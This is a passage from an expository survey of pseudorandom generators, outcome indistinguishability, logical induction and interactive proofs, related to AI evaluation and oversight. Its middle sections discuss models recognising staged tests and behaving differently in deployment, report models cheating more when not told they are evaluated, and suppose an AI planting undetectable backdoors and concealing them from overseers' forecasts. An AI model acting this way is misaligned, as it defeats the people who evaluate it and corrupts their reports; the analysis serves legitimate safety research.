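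These n differences add up to ε, so at least one of them, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, is ε/n or more. The hybrids Hᵢ and Hᵢ₋₁ differ only in the ith bit, which comes from the generator in Hᵢ and from a coin in Hᵢ₋₁.

A predictor can exploit that difference. It reads the generator's first i − 1 bits, flips a coin to choose a guess b for the next one, fills the remaining n − i places with coin flips, and runs D on the result. If D outputs 1, it predicts b, and otherwise it predicts the opposite of b. When b is right, D outputs 1 with probability pᵢ. Let q be the probability that D outputs 1 when b is wrong. Since b is right half the time, pᵢ₋₁ = (pᵢ + q)/2. The predictor succeeds if b is right and D outputs 1, or if b is wrong and D outputs 0, so its chance of success is

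pᵢ/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) ≥ 1/2 + ε/n.

A very bad generator illustrates the argument. It takes two random bits, x and y, and outputs x, y, and a third bit that is 1 exactly when x and y differ. The three outputs always contain an even number of 1s, so a tester that checks for an even count outputs 1 every time on the generator and half the time on coin flips, which gives ε = 1/2. The first two hybrid steps change nothing, because two generator bits followed by a coin flip are still three fair flips. The whole advantage comes from the third step, where the predictor gets the third bit right every time, although the argument guarantees a success probability of only 1/2 + 1/6.

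Dividing by n doesn't matter asymptotically, because a negligible advantage is still negligible after multiplying by n, but it can matter a lot at concrete sizes. This argument guarantees that no tester has an advantage above 1% on a million bits only if nobody can predict any bit with probability above 0.50000001. Confirming a bias that small by experiment would take quadrillions of predictions.

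### Generators that are faster or slower than their testers

Cryptographers need a pseudorandom generator that runs faster than the adversaries it has to fool. A phone has to encrypt a message in milliseconds, while an eavesdropper may analyze the result for years. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the usual requirement that the generator G run in polynomial time and that every polynomial-size circuit have only a negligible advantage in distinguishing its output from random bits. If G takes n² steps, the guarantee still covers testers that take n⁵⁰.

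Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali built such a generator in the early 1980s from modular exponentiation. It uses a large prime p and a suitable base g. The state after x is gˣ mod p. Each state contributes one bit, which is 1 if the state lies in the lower half of the range and 0 otherwise. With p = 23, g = 5 and a seed of 22, the states are 22, 1, 5, 20 and 12, which give the bits 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The generator outputs these bits in reverse order.

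Reversing the output order makes the security proof short. Anyone who knows a state can compute all later states, and so every bit the generator has already output. A method for predicting the next output bit would therefore reveal, from gˣ mod p alone, whether x lies in the lower half of the range. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who can do this noticeably better than by guessing can recover x. Recovering x is the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known efficient solution on ordinary computers for large, well-chosen primes. Yao's theorem extends the guarantee from prediction to every efficient test.

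Cryptographic generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby published a proof that any one-way function can be turned into a generator. Conversely, a generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function, because anyone who could find a seed for a given output could also tell outputs from coin flips.

In the late 1980s, Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson wanted instead to remove the coin flips from randomised algorithms by running an algorithm on every output of a generator and taking a majority vote. The algorithm is the tester here, and its running time is fixed in advance, so the generator can be slower than the algorithm. But the generator's seed must be very short, because the method has to go through every possible seed.

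The Nisan–Wigderson generator starts from a function f that is hard for small circuits. It picks many subsets of the seed's bits, any two of which have few bits in common, and applies f to each subset to get one output bit. If a tester could tell the output from coin flips, the hybrid argument would give a predictor for some output bit from the earlier ones. Once the seed bits outside that bit's subset are fixed, each earlier output depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so a small table can hold its values. Combining the predictor with these tables would give a small circuit that computes f correctly more often than chance, which contradicts the hardness of f.

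*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) states a strong version of this kind of result. Suppose a function f takes c log n bits and every circuit computing it has size at least n^(δc), for some fixed δ > 0 and a suitably large constant c. Then a generator that reads the full table of f can stretch a seed of d log n bits to n bits, for another constant d, and fool every circuit of size n with error 1/n. With d = 3 and n = 1,000, the seed would have about 30 bits and a billion possible values. A laptop can search through all of them but a circuit of size 1,000 cannot, so the guarantee fails against a tester with moderately more computing power.

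The two kinds of generator also need different assumptions. If P equalled NP, no cryptographic generator could exist, because finding a seed that produces a given output is an NP problem. The Nisan–Wigderson assumption, which concerns functions that may take exponential time to compute, would hold even then.

The cryptographic generator resembles a weaker party trying to fool a stronger one, such as an evaluator with a modest budget who stages scenes for a frontier model. The Nisan–Wigderson generator resembles a powerful system whose output a weaker judge examines. The powerful system has the easier task because it can plan around the judge's limits, but it is no longer guaranteed to fool the judge if the judge later gets a larger computer.

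### Testers with little memory

Limiting a tester's memory instead of its time allows guarantees without any hardness assumption. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, contrasts this with the time-limited case, where comparable results still depend on unproved assumptions. The memory-limited tester is weak because it sees each random bit only once and must use memory to remember it.

Suppose a tester reads 2n bits once, in order, and has to decide whether bits i and n + i are both 1 for an odd number of positions i. It has to keep essentially the whole first half in memory until it reads the second half. Hoza notes that simple arguments of this kind give optimal lower bounds for read-once testers, but that nothing comparable exists for testers that can reread their random bits.

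Nisan used this weakness in the early 1990s to build a generator that needs no unproven assumption. It starts with a short random block x and a randomly chosen hash function h, and outputs x followed by h(x). After reading x, a tester with little memory has kept only a few bits about it, so h(x) looks almost like a new random block. Each repetition uses a new hash function and doubles the output's length. For a tester with memory proportional to log n, the seed is (log n)² bits long, up to a constant factor. Ideally, the seed would be a constant times log n bits long, since a machine could then try every seed without using much more memory than the tester.

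Such a generator would have proved that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to log n, roughly enough to hold a fixed number of pointers into the input. BPL is the class that a machine with the same memory can solve if it may also flip coins and err with probability at most 1/3, and RL is the version in which it may err only on yes-instances. Before 2026, the best general method for removing the coin flips, due to Hoza, needed memory of about (log n)^(3/2), reduced by a small factor.

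OpenAI proved in an October 2026 preprint that all three classes are equal. Randomness therefore does not expand the set of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve, and the proof uses no hardness assumption. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also posted a proof in Lean, and explains that such proofs are laborious because even an obvious claim about what a machine can compute within its limits needs a long formal argument. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) says that the Lean statement covers the equality for machines that always halt in polynomial time, but not the numerical bounds of the full construction.

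The proof does not appear to supply a generator, and Xie does not describe any way to shorten Nisan's seed. By Xie's account, the proof works on the machine's configuration graph, which maps all the states the machine can be in and the transitions between them. It repeatedly corrects and copies parts of this graph until the probability of acceptance is easy to estimate, replacing the older approach of feeding the machine pseudorandom bits. A generator's output cannot depend on the particular tester, because the same strings must fool every tester in the class.

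If a machine accepts 70% of random strings, the new method can estimate that figure by reading the machine's program and input. A generator would instead supply a short list of strings, about 70% of which the machine accepts. The same list would also approximate the acceptance rate of any other machine with as little memory. An evaluator who can read the tester's program may need only the new method, but one who faces an unknown tester needs a generator.

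Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026) have already extended the result in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*. They proved that a machine with logarithmic memory gains nothing from reading each random bit up to k times instead of once, for any constant k, so by OpenAI's theorem those machines don't need randomness either. Whether time-limited machines need randomness is as open as before. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of the results OpenAI released that day brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP. The theorem also doesn't remove the need for secret random challenges, because it applies to a machine working on a fixed input, not to a forger who answers after seeing the tester's choices.

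### When the AI is the tester

An AI system under evaluation can itself act as a tester. It reads a scene, such as a coding task or a customer's complaint, and may try to work out whether an evaluator staged it. If it can tell, it can behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

Indistinguishability would limit how much a model's behaviour could differ between tests and real use. Let X be the evaluator's scenes and Y be real use, and suppose that no tester with the combined computing power of the model and a grader can tell X from Y with an advantage above ε. Then the rate of any behaviour the grader can recognise differs by at most ε between X and Y, because the model followed by the grader is one of those testers. If ε is 0.02 and the model deletes files without permission in 1% of the scenes, it does so in at most 3% of real sessions.

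The bound is much less useful for rare disasters, because even with the same ε, a behaviour that occurs in one real session in 10,000 might never occur in the scenes. Clues can also accumulate across scenes. By the hybrid argument, if one scene gives an advantage of at most ε, then 100 independent scenes give at most 100ε. For ε = 0.02 that is 2, which sets no limit because an advantage cannot exceed 1.

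Pseudorandom generators imitate coin flips, which have an exact mathematical description, but they do not provide scenes with a small ε. If an evaluator had a program that turned coin flips into perfectly realistic sessions, a generator could supply the flips while adding little to ε, but nobody has such a program. Real use consists of requests that people have not made yet, and many of those people will react to what the model does. Blum and Micali showed that a successful tester would solve a famous hard problem, but there is no comparable argument that a model would have to solve a hard problem to notice that a company's email archive is fake.

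Cryptography can even favour the model. A live website may send a fresh message signed with a private key that the evaluator does not have. The model can check the signature in a fraction of a second, but the evaluator cannot forge one for a simulated copy of the site. Hidden behaviour that waits for such a signature would never appear in the tests. The evaluator could connect the test to the real site, which creates risks, or remove the signature from deployment. The second option reduces ε just as much as the first, because it makes deployment look more like the test.

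Another approach is to build test scenarios from recorded traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Using recorded requests removes the most obvious signs of staging. But once the new model replies differently from the old one, the rest of the recording no longer fits, and the evaluators have to invent what follows.

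### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured it by asking models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, while the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people were better at spotting evaluations in agentic transcripts, where a model carries out a task in many steps with tools, than in chats.

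An AUC can be converted into a minimum advantage. If the best cut-off on the scores gives an advantage of J, the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUC of 0.83 requires an advantage of at least 0.42, and 0.92 requires at least 0.60. These are averages over one collection of transcripts, and better-made scenes might give lower figures. But models have become far more capable since 2025, and an evaluator could hardly assume an ε near 0.02 for ordinary benchmarks.

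*EvalDetectBench* (2026) updates the design. It collects new evaluation transcripts for each model, so that they reflect that model's own behaviour, and then asks a judge model whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The suite has 413 evaluation transcripts, of which 98 are agentic, and 333 deployment transcripts, of which 145 are agentic. Because agentic transcripts make up a larger share of the deployment set, a judge that labelled every chat as evaluation and every agentic transcript as deployment would have an advantage of about 0.20 without using the content. Results are therefore more informative when reported separately for chats and agentic transcripts.

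Noticing a test unprompted and acting on it is different from classifying transcripts on request. Anthropic looks for this unprompted behaviour by examining a model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

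cheema objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The 43% is also not an advantage in the sense used here, because every audit is a test. A model that suspected a test in 43% of real sessions too would have learned nothing from its suspicions. Evaluators would need the same measurement on real traffic to know.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether telling a model it is being evaluated changes its behaviour. The task offered the model a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The comparison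 used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment also did not measure how often the model would notice a test without being told.

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, or staged temptations. But it did exploit a flaw in a task from the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 that nobody had designed as a honeypot. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 had cheated roughly three times as often in the honeypots.

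How misleading a test is depends on how well the model can detect it and how much the model changes its behavior when it suspects a test. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it believes a task is real and 7% when it believes it is in a test, and that it tells the two apart with an advantage of 0.42. Its cheating rate would then be about 0.42 × 27, or 11 percentage points, higher in real use than in tests. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different models and tasks. The gap would disappear if either factor fell to zero, so training a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test could remove it even where testers cannot make tests realistic.

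## Forecasts built to pass every efficient test

While a pseudorandom generator uses a simple deterministic program to imitate coin flips, a forecast can use coin flips to imitate a world that may follow very complicated laws. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied when efficient testers cannot tell such an imitation from reality, and how much computing a forecaster needs to pass their tests.

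Take a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. Let i be a random patient from some population, let o be 1 if that patient really survives and 0 if not, and let p(i) be the program's prediction. To simulate an outcome õ for the same patient, flip a coin that comes up 1 with probability p(i). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of testers and an error ε, if

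|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every tester A in the class.

Each tester sees real patients, paired with either real or simulated outcomes. The tests in Sandroni's theorem must pass every honest expert, whatever process generates the outcomes. These testers don't have to meet that requirement, because neither of their outputs counts as a pass. A tester may output 1 more often when two groups of patients survive at similar rates. This would be an unfair test of experts, since the rates might really differ, but it is a legitimate way to compare real outcomes with simulated ones. The forecaster also isn't ignorant, because it can learn from past outcomes in the same population.

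Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access that a tester may have to the predictor:

- With no access, the tester sees only a patient's file and an outcome, which may be real or simulated.
- With sample access, it also sees the prediction for that patient.
- With oracle access, it can ask for predictions about any other patients, including invented ones.
- With code access, it can read the program.

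Seeing the predictions already makes a large difference to what testers can detect. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of surviving, but a predictor gives each one either 0% or 100% by a fixed rule that looks random to the testers. Without the predictions, testers can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the predictor, because survival looks random in both and about half the patients survive. With the predictions, a tester can output 1 whenever the outcome matches the prediction. Simulated outcomes always match and real ones match half the time, so the tester's advantage is 1/2.

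The lower two levels correspond to standards of fairness that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, so that about 70% of smokers given a 70% chance of survival do survive, and likewise for women over 60. Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction be right within each group. Dwork and colleagues proved that sample access corresponds to multicalibration and that no access corresponds to multiaccuracy, with some change in the error. Recognising the groups takes about as much computing as running the testers.

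Each group defines a tester that outputs 1 only for members who survived. The tester's advantage is the error in the group's average prediction multiplied by the group's share of the population. If predictions are 20 percentage points too high for a tenth of the patients, the advantage is 0.02. With ε = 0.02, a predictor could therefore be completely wrong about a group that makes up 1% of patients and still meet the definition.

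### Correcting the predictor

The construction starts by predicting 50% for everybody. It then looks for a tester A in the class with an advantage above ε. Let Δ be the rate at which A outputs 1 on real outcomes minus the rate on simulated ones. The construction adds

(Δ/2) × [A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)]

to the prediction for each patient i, keeping the result between 0 and 1. It repeats this until no tester in the class has an advantage above ε.

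Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, 80% of the young and 30% of the old survive, and ε = 0.05. The initial prediction is 50% for everyone. One tester outputs 1 only for young survivors, and a second outputs 1 only for old survivors. The first tester outputs 1 at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on simulated ones, so its advantage Δ is 0.15 and the prediction for young patients rises by 7.5 points to 57.5%. Three more corrections raise it to 63.1%, 67.3% and 70.5%, which reduces the advantage to 0.047. For old patients, three corrections lower the prediction to 45%, 41.3% and 38.4%, which reduces the second tester's advantage to 0.042. Both advantages are now below ε, so the process stops, with predictions 9.5 points too low for the young and 8.4 points too high for the old. Errors this large can remain because ε is measured against the whole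 population, and each group is only half of it.

A potential argument shows that the process always stops. The potential is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true probability, which is at most 1/4 at the start, when every prediction is 50%. Each correction moves the predictions towards the truth, which reduces the potential by Δ², though overshooting can add back up to Δ²/4. Since |Δ| > ε, each correction reduces the potential by more than 3ε²/4, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 133, though the example needed only seven.

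The class might also include a tester that recognises a genetic marker carried by half of the young patients. All the carriers survive, while only 60% of the other young patients do. The tester outputs 1 for carriers who survive, at a rate of 0.25 in reality and 0.25 × 0.705 = 0.176 in simulation. The difference, an advantage of 0.074, triggers more corrections. The earlier testers could not have detected this error because they did not use the marker. Similarly, some process that no tester in the class can compute might determine every patient's outcome in advance, and a forecast of 80% would still be indistinguishable from reality to these testers.

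A tester that examines 100 records at once is harder to fool. By the hybrid argument, an ε of 0.0005 is enough to keep the tester's advantage to at most 0.05, but this raises the upper bound on the number of corrections from 133 to about 1.3 million.

### The cost of fooling testers with more access

When testers have no access or sample access, Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor about 1/ε² times as large as the testers is enough to pass their tests, up to a constant factor. Each correction adds at most three times the size of a tester, so the seven corrections in the example would add at most 21 times that size. This bound holds however complicated reality is. A forecaster with moderately more computing power than its testers can therefore always give forecasts that they cannot distinguish from the truth.

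The forecaster's task is much harder when testers can query the predictor. A tester that makes ten queries needs ten copies of the current predictor to answer them, and each correction uses the tester twice. The predictor can therefore grow by a factor of about 21 with each correction, or about 1.8 billion after seven. In general, its size may be exponential in 1/ε². For testers that read the predictor's code and run in polynomial time, the bound is doubly exponential.

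This growth is partly unavoidable, because a weak tester can use the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. Consider counting cliques, which are groups of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. To count the cliques of four nodes, a tester can ask for the number of triangles among each node's neighbours, add up the answers and divide by four. The answers about four-node cliques help in the same way with five-node cliques, and so on. A predictor that passes at every level must therefore solve the hardest level, even though the tester could not have solved it alone. (The full proof turns the counts into yes-or-no outcomes and uses a method for tolerating occasional wrong answers.)

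Dwork and colleagues conclude from this argument that no fixed polynomial in the testers' size and 1/ε can bound the computation the predictor needs, assuming that counting k-node cliques takes a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to k. They also show that queries help only if the tester can choose them after seeing the case. A short summary of queries made beforehand gives no more power than sample access. They therefore argue that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, need at least the ability to query the program, not just a file of past predictions.

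These bounds cover the size of the finished predictor but not the computation needed to find it. The number of real outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of testers, but trying every tester in turn takes time proportional to their number. This is infeasible when the testers are all circuits of even a modest size. Dwork and colleagues note that a general shortcut is unlikely, although faster searches exist for some structured classes of testers.

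### The regularity lemma

The no-access version already existed in complexity theory. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that any function, however complex, has a randomised simulator of size about s/ε² that fools every tester of size s, up to an error of ε. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) points out that this guarantee is exactly multiaccuracy. The 2009 result is called the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after Endre Szemerédi's theorem that any large, dense network can be split into a small number of parts with random-looking connections between most pairs of parts. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's theorem, and multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker version by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan.

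One consequence is Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. If every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least, say, 10% of inputs, then small circuits can hardly do better than guessing on some sizeable set of inputs. The simulator suggests why. A small circuit could follow the simulator's prediction wherever it is close to 0 or 1, so the errors must be concentrated where the prediction is uncertain, and there the tests can detect no further pattern. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses calibration and multiaccuracy to prove a version for functions with more than two possible values.

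*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) explains that the computational complexity of multicalibration, the stronger guarantee, necessarily grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, while that of the regularity lemma grows only polynomially. It proves a version of intermediate strength whose complexity also grows polynomially. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends outcome indistinguishability to richer outcomes and to forecasts that arrive one at a time.

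In the regularity lemma the simulator is larger than the testers, and Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan gave examples that seemed to show it had to be. Dwork and Tankala (2025) show in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* that, for any yes-or-no function on n-bit inputs and with ε = 1/10, there is a size s, polynomial in n, such that some simulator of size s fools every tester of size up to s¹⁰⁰. The earlier examples don't rule this out because they choose a difficult function after fixing the simulator's size, whereas here s can depend on the function.

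The proof again relies on the limited number of corrections. The construction starts with a small simulator of size s and searches for a tester of size up to s¹⁰⁰ that catches it. If there is one, it is used to correct the simulator, which becomes much larger, and the search repeats with the higher limit. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the search eventually fails, leaving a simulator that fools testers far larger than itself. This shows that a forecaster can in principle fool testers with much more computing than it has, but s may have reached n to the power 10³⁰⁰ by then, which makes this forecaster impossible to run in practice.

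*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares this with a 2024 theorem that the neural network with the lowest squared error for its size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. If a slightly larger network could remove a detectable pattern of errors, the squared error would drop noticeably, and such a drop can happen only a few times. Real training may not find the best network of a given size, so the theorem does not establish that deployed models are multicalibrated.

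### Prices for unproved mathematics

The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is fixed, but nobody can compute it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked what probability a reasoner should give to claims such as "this digit is a 7". Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 30% must buy or sell shares at 30 cents. A slow process publishes proofs as the days pass. On day n, a trader can compute for a time polynomial in n before choosing its trades. Its holdings are then valued under every way of marking statements true or false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems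 published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would grow until the proof appeared, and after that it would be certain to gain 50 cents a day. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price. For the same reason, its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, provided the digits look random even to reasoners with as much computing power as the inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the general argument that a trader could profit from any pattern in mathematics that it can identify in polynomial time and that the prices don't reflect.

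Garrabrant and colleagues construct such prices in three steps.

1. For a single trader, the algorithm anticipates the day's strategy and finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain then stays below $1.
2. A budgeting routine limits the losses that each trader can risk.
3. Another routine combines all the polynomial-time traders into one, adding more of them every day, so that prices which withstand the combined trader withstand them all.

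The first step works because traders have to respond continuously to prices. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, it does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. Without continuity, a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no safe price, because a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above.

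The same statement shows that the market needs more computing than the traders. If a polynomial-time trader could calculate the day's price in advance, it could decide beforehand whether to buy or sell, gain at least 50 cents, and wait for that bet to settle before making another. So no polynomial-time method can calculate all of a logical inductor's prices. The construction takes far more computing than this argument requires, because it searches for each day's prices by brute force. For 30 statements priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible lists of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

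The guarantee also never applies to a particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its prices could be nonsense for the first million years. In outcome indistinguishability, by contrast, the error is at most ε as soon as the predictor is finished.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a related standard at about the same time, the optimal polynomial-time estimator. It runs in polynomial time, and no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower average squared error on inputs from a given distribution. Its errors cannot be noticeably correlated with anything a polynomial-time method can compute, because otherwise a small correction would reduce them. Kosoy and Appel proved that such estimators exist for certain classes of problems. Prover–estimator debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, also relies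 on probabilities that an efficient opponent cannot show to be wrong.

### Using the forecasts for oversight

A forecast that the testers cannot distinguish from the truth is nearly as good as the truth for decisions they can evaluate. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether each change to a company's software contains a serious flaw. Reviewing a change costs 0.1, missing a flaw costs 1, and the company reviews every change with a forecast above 10%. A tester can apply this rule to a change and output 1 with probability equal to the resulting cost. Because the tester's advantage is at most ε, the average cost that the company calculates from the forecasts is within ε of the real average.

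So no rival rule can do much better, provided a tester in the class can also calculate the rival's cost. The company's rule has the lowest possible average cost on simulated outcomes, because the forecasts are the true probabilities there. Moving from simulated to real outcomes changes each rule's average cost by at most ε, so a rival's average cost on real outcomes can be at most 2ε below the company's.

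*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that a guarantee of this kind, covering a whole family of costs and rival rules, is equivalent to calibration combined with multiaccuracy. Omniprediction is weaker. It requires only that decisions based on the forecasts do about as well as the rivals, and does not require the average forecast to be right. An overseer who wants to know how much risk there is, and not only what to do about it, needs the stronger guarantee. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) constructs predictors that satisfy any finite family of tests at a nearly optimal rate without randomizing, giving each case a single fixed number.

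The forecasts may still be wrong about everything the testers cannot compute. Suppose 2% of the changes contain a backdoor that no tester can recognise, and investigators later learn which ones. The testers cannot distinguish a forecast of 2% for every change from reality, and a company relying on that forecast reviews nothing. But a system that planted the backdoors and can locate them could give the same forecast. From the forecasts and outcomes alone, the testers cannot tell whether the system is unable to locate the backdoors or is concealing their locations. Testers with access to the system's code might be able to tell, if they could find and run the part that recognises the backdoors. If investigators never discover the backdoors, they will record no flaws, and a forecast of 0% will pass.

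The guarantee also holds only on average over a fixed population. An attacker who can choose which changes to submit may pick mostly those where the forecasts are wrong.

If a new tool exposes a pattern that the old testers missed, overseers can continue the construction from the current predictor instead of starting again. The squared error that earlier corrections removed stays removed, so the limit of 1/(3ε²) applies to the total number of corrections, however many times the overseers upgrade their tools.

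## Interactive proofs with an unlimited prover

The testers in the last section had to find every flaw themselves, so they missed any pattern too complex for them to compute. An interactive proof lets the tester, called the verifier, question a prover with far more computing power. The prover may lie, but the verifier can use the prover's answers to confirm claims it could not work out alone. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985, and László Babai published a similar idea the same year.

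In a well-known example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look the same to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, however much computing it has, and its chance of guessing right in 20 repetitions is about one in a million. The test therefore lets a tester check that somebody else can tell two things apart, even when she cannot do so herself.

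The verifier in this example hides her coin flips. In Babai's version, the prover sees each flip as soon as the verifier makes it, but not before. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any claim with a hidden-coin proof also has a public-coin one, so hiding the flips adds no power in general, as long as the prover cannot predict the next question.

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have an interactive proof. An efficient verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the prover follows the protocol, and no prover can make it accept a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the protocol can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

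### The sumcheck protocol

Most of the results in this section rely on a protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. With n variables, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, too many for the verifier to add up.

A small example uses the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ with arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) add up to 3.

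1. The prover sends a polynomial in x₁ alone, which should equal g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1). The honest message is 3x₁. The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1, gets 0 + 3 = 3, and continues.
2. The verifier draws a random number r₁ from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in x₂, which should equal g(5, x₂). The honest message is 5x₂ + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 10, which add up to 15 as required.
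4. The verifier draws r₂ = 7. The last message gives 5 × 7 + 5 = 40. She computes g(5, 7) = 35 + 5 = 40 herself and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a sum of 4. It cannot send 3x₁, because the first check would fail, so it might send 4x₁. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at 0, so the prover is left with another false claim unless the verifier draws 0. If r₁ = 5, the prover must defend a sum of 20 when the true sum is 15. It could send 10x₂ + 5, which passes the next check but agrees with the true line only at 0. If r₂ = 7, the prover's line gives 75 but the true value is 40, so the verifier rejects. *State of the Art Report* (2023) compares the procedure to a television detective questioning a suspect.

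The prover can choose where its false line crosses the true one, but it has to choose before the verifier draws. It therefore has at most 1 chance in 101 of escaping in each round, and at most 2/101, or about 2%, overall. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most

(number of variables × degree) / (size of the field),

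where the degree is the highest power of any single variable. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a machine-checked proof of a bound of this form. The bound is statistical, so extra computing does not help the prover.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of g. If each variable appears to at most the third power and the field has 10¹⁸ elements, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. She must evaluate g at a point like (5, 7), even though the claim covers only inputs of 0s and 1s. This is a problem when g contains something she cannot write down.

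### From sums to PSPACE

Sumcheck can prove claims about logic once the prover and verifier replace logical operations with arithmetic that gives the same results on 0 and 1. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Adi Shamir used this translation to construct an interactive proof for every problem in PSPACE. He only had to handle formulas of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", because an efficient method can turn any PSPACE problem into one. Such a formula is like a board game in which a player is winning if every move by the opponent has a good reply.

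The statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y are each 0 or 1, can be checked with arithmetic. The polynomial x + y − 2xy equals 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. "There is a y" means the polynomial equals 1 at y = 0 or at y = 1. Its values there are x and 1 − x, and the rule for "or" combines them into 1 − x + x². "For every x" multiplies this new polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, which gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the statement is true. The protocol starts with the prover's claim that this final value is 1. The verifier then removes one quantifier per round until only the original formula is left, which she evaluates at a random point.

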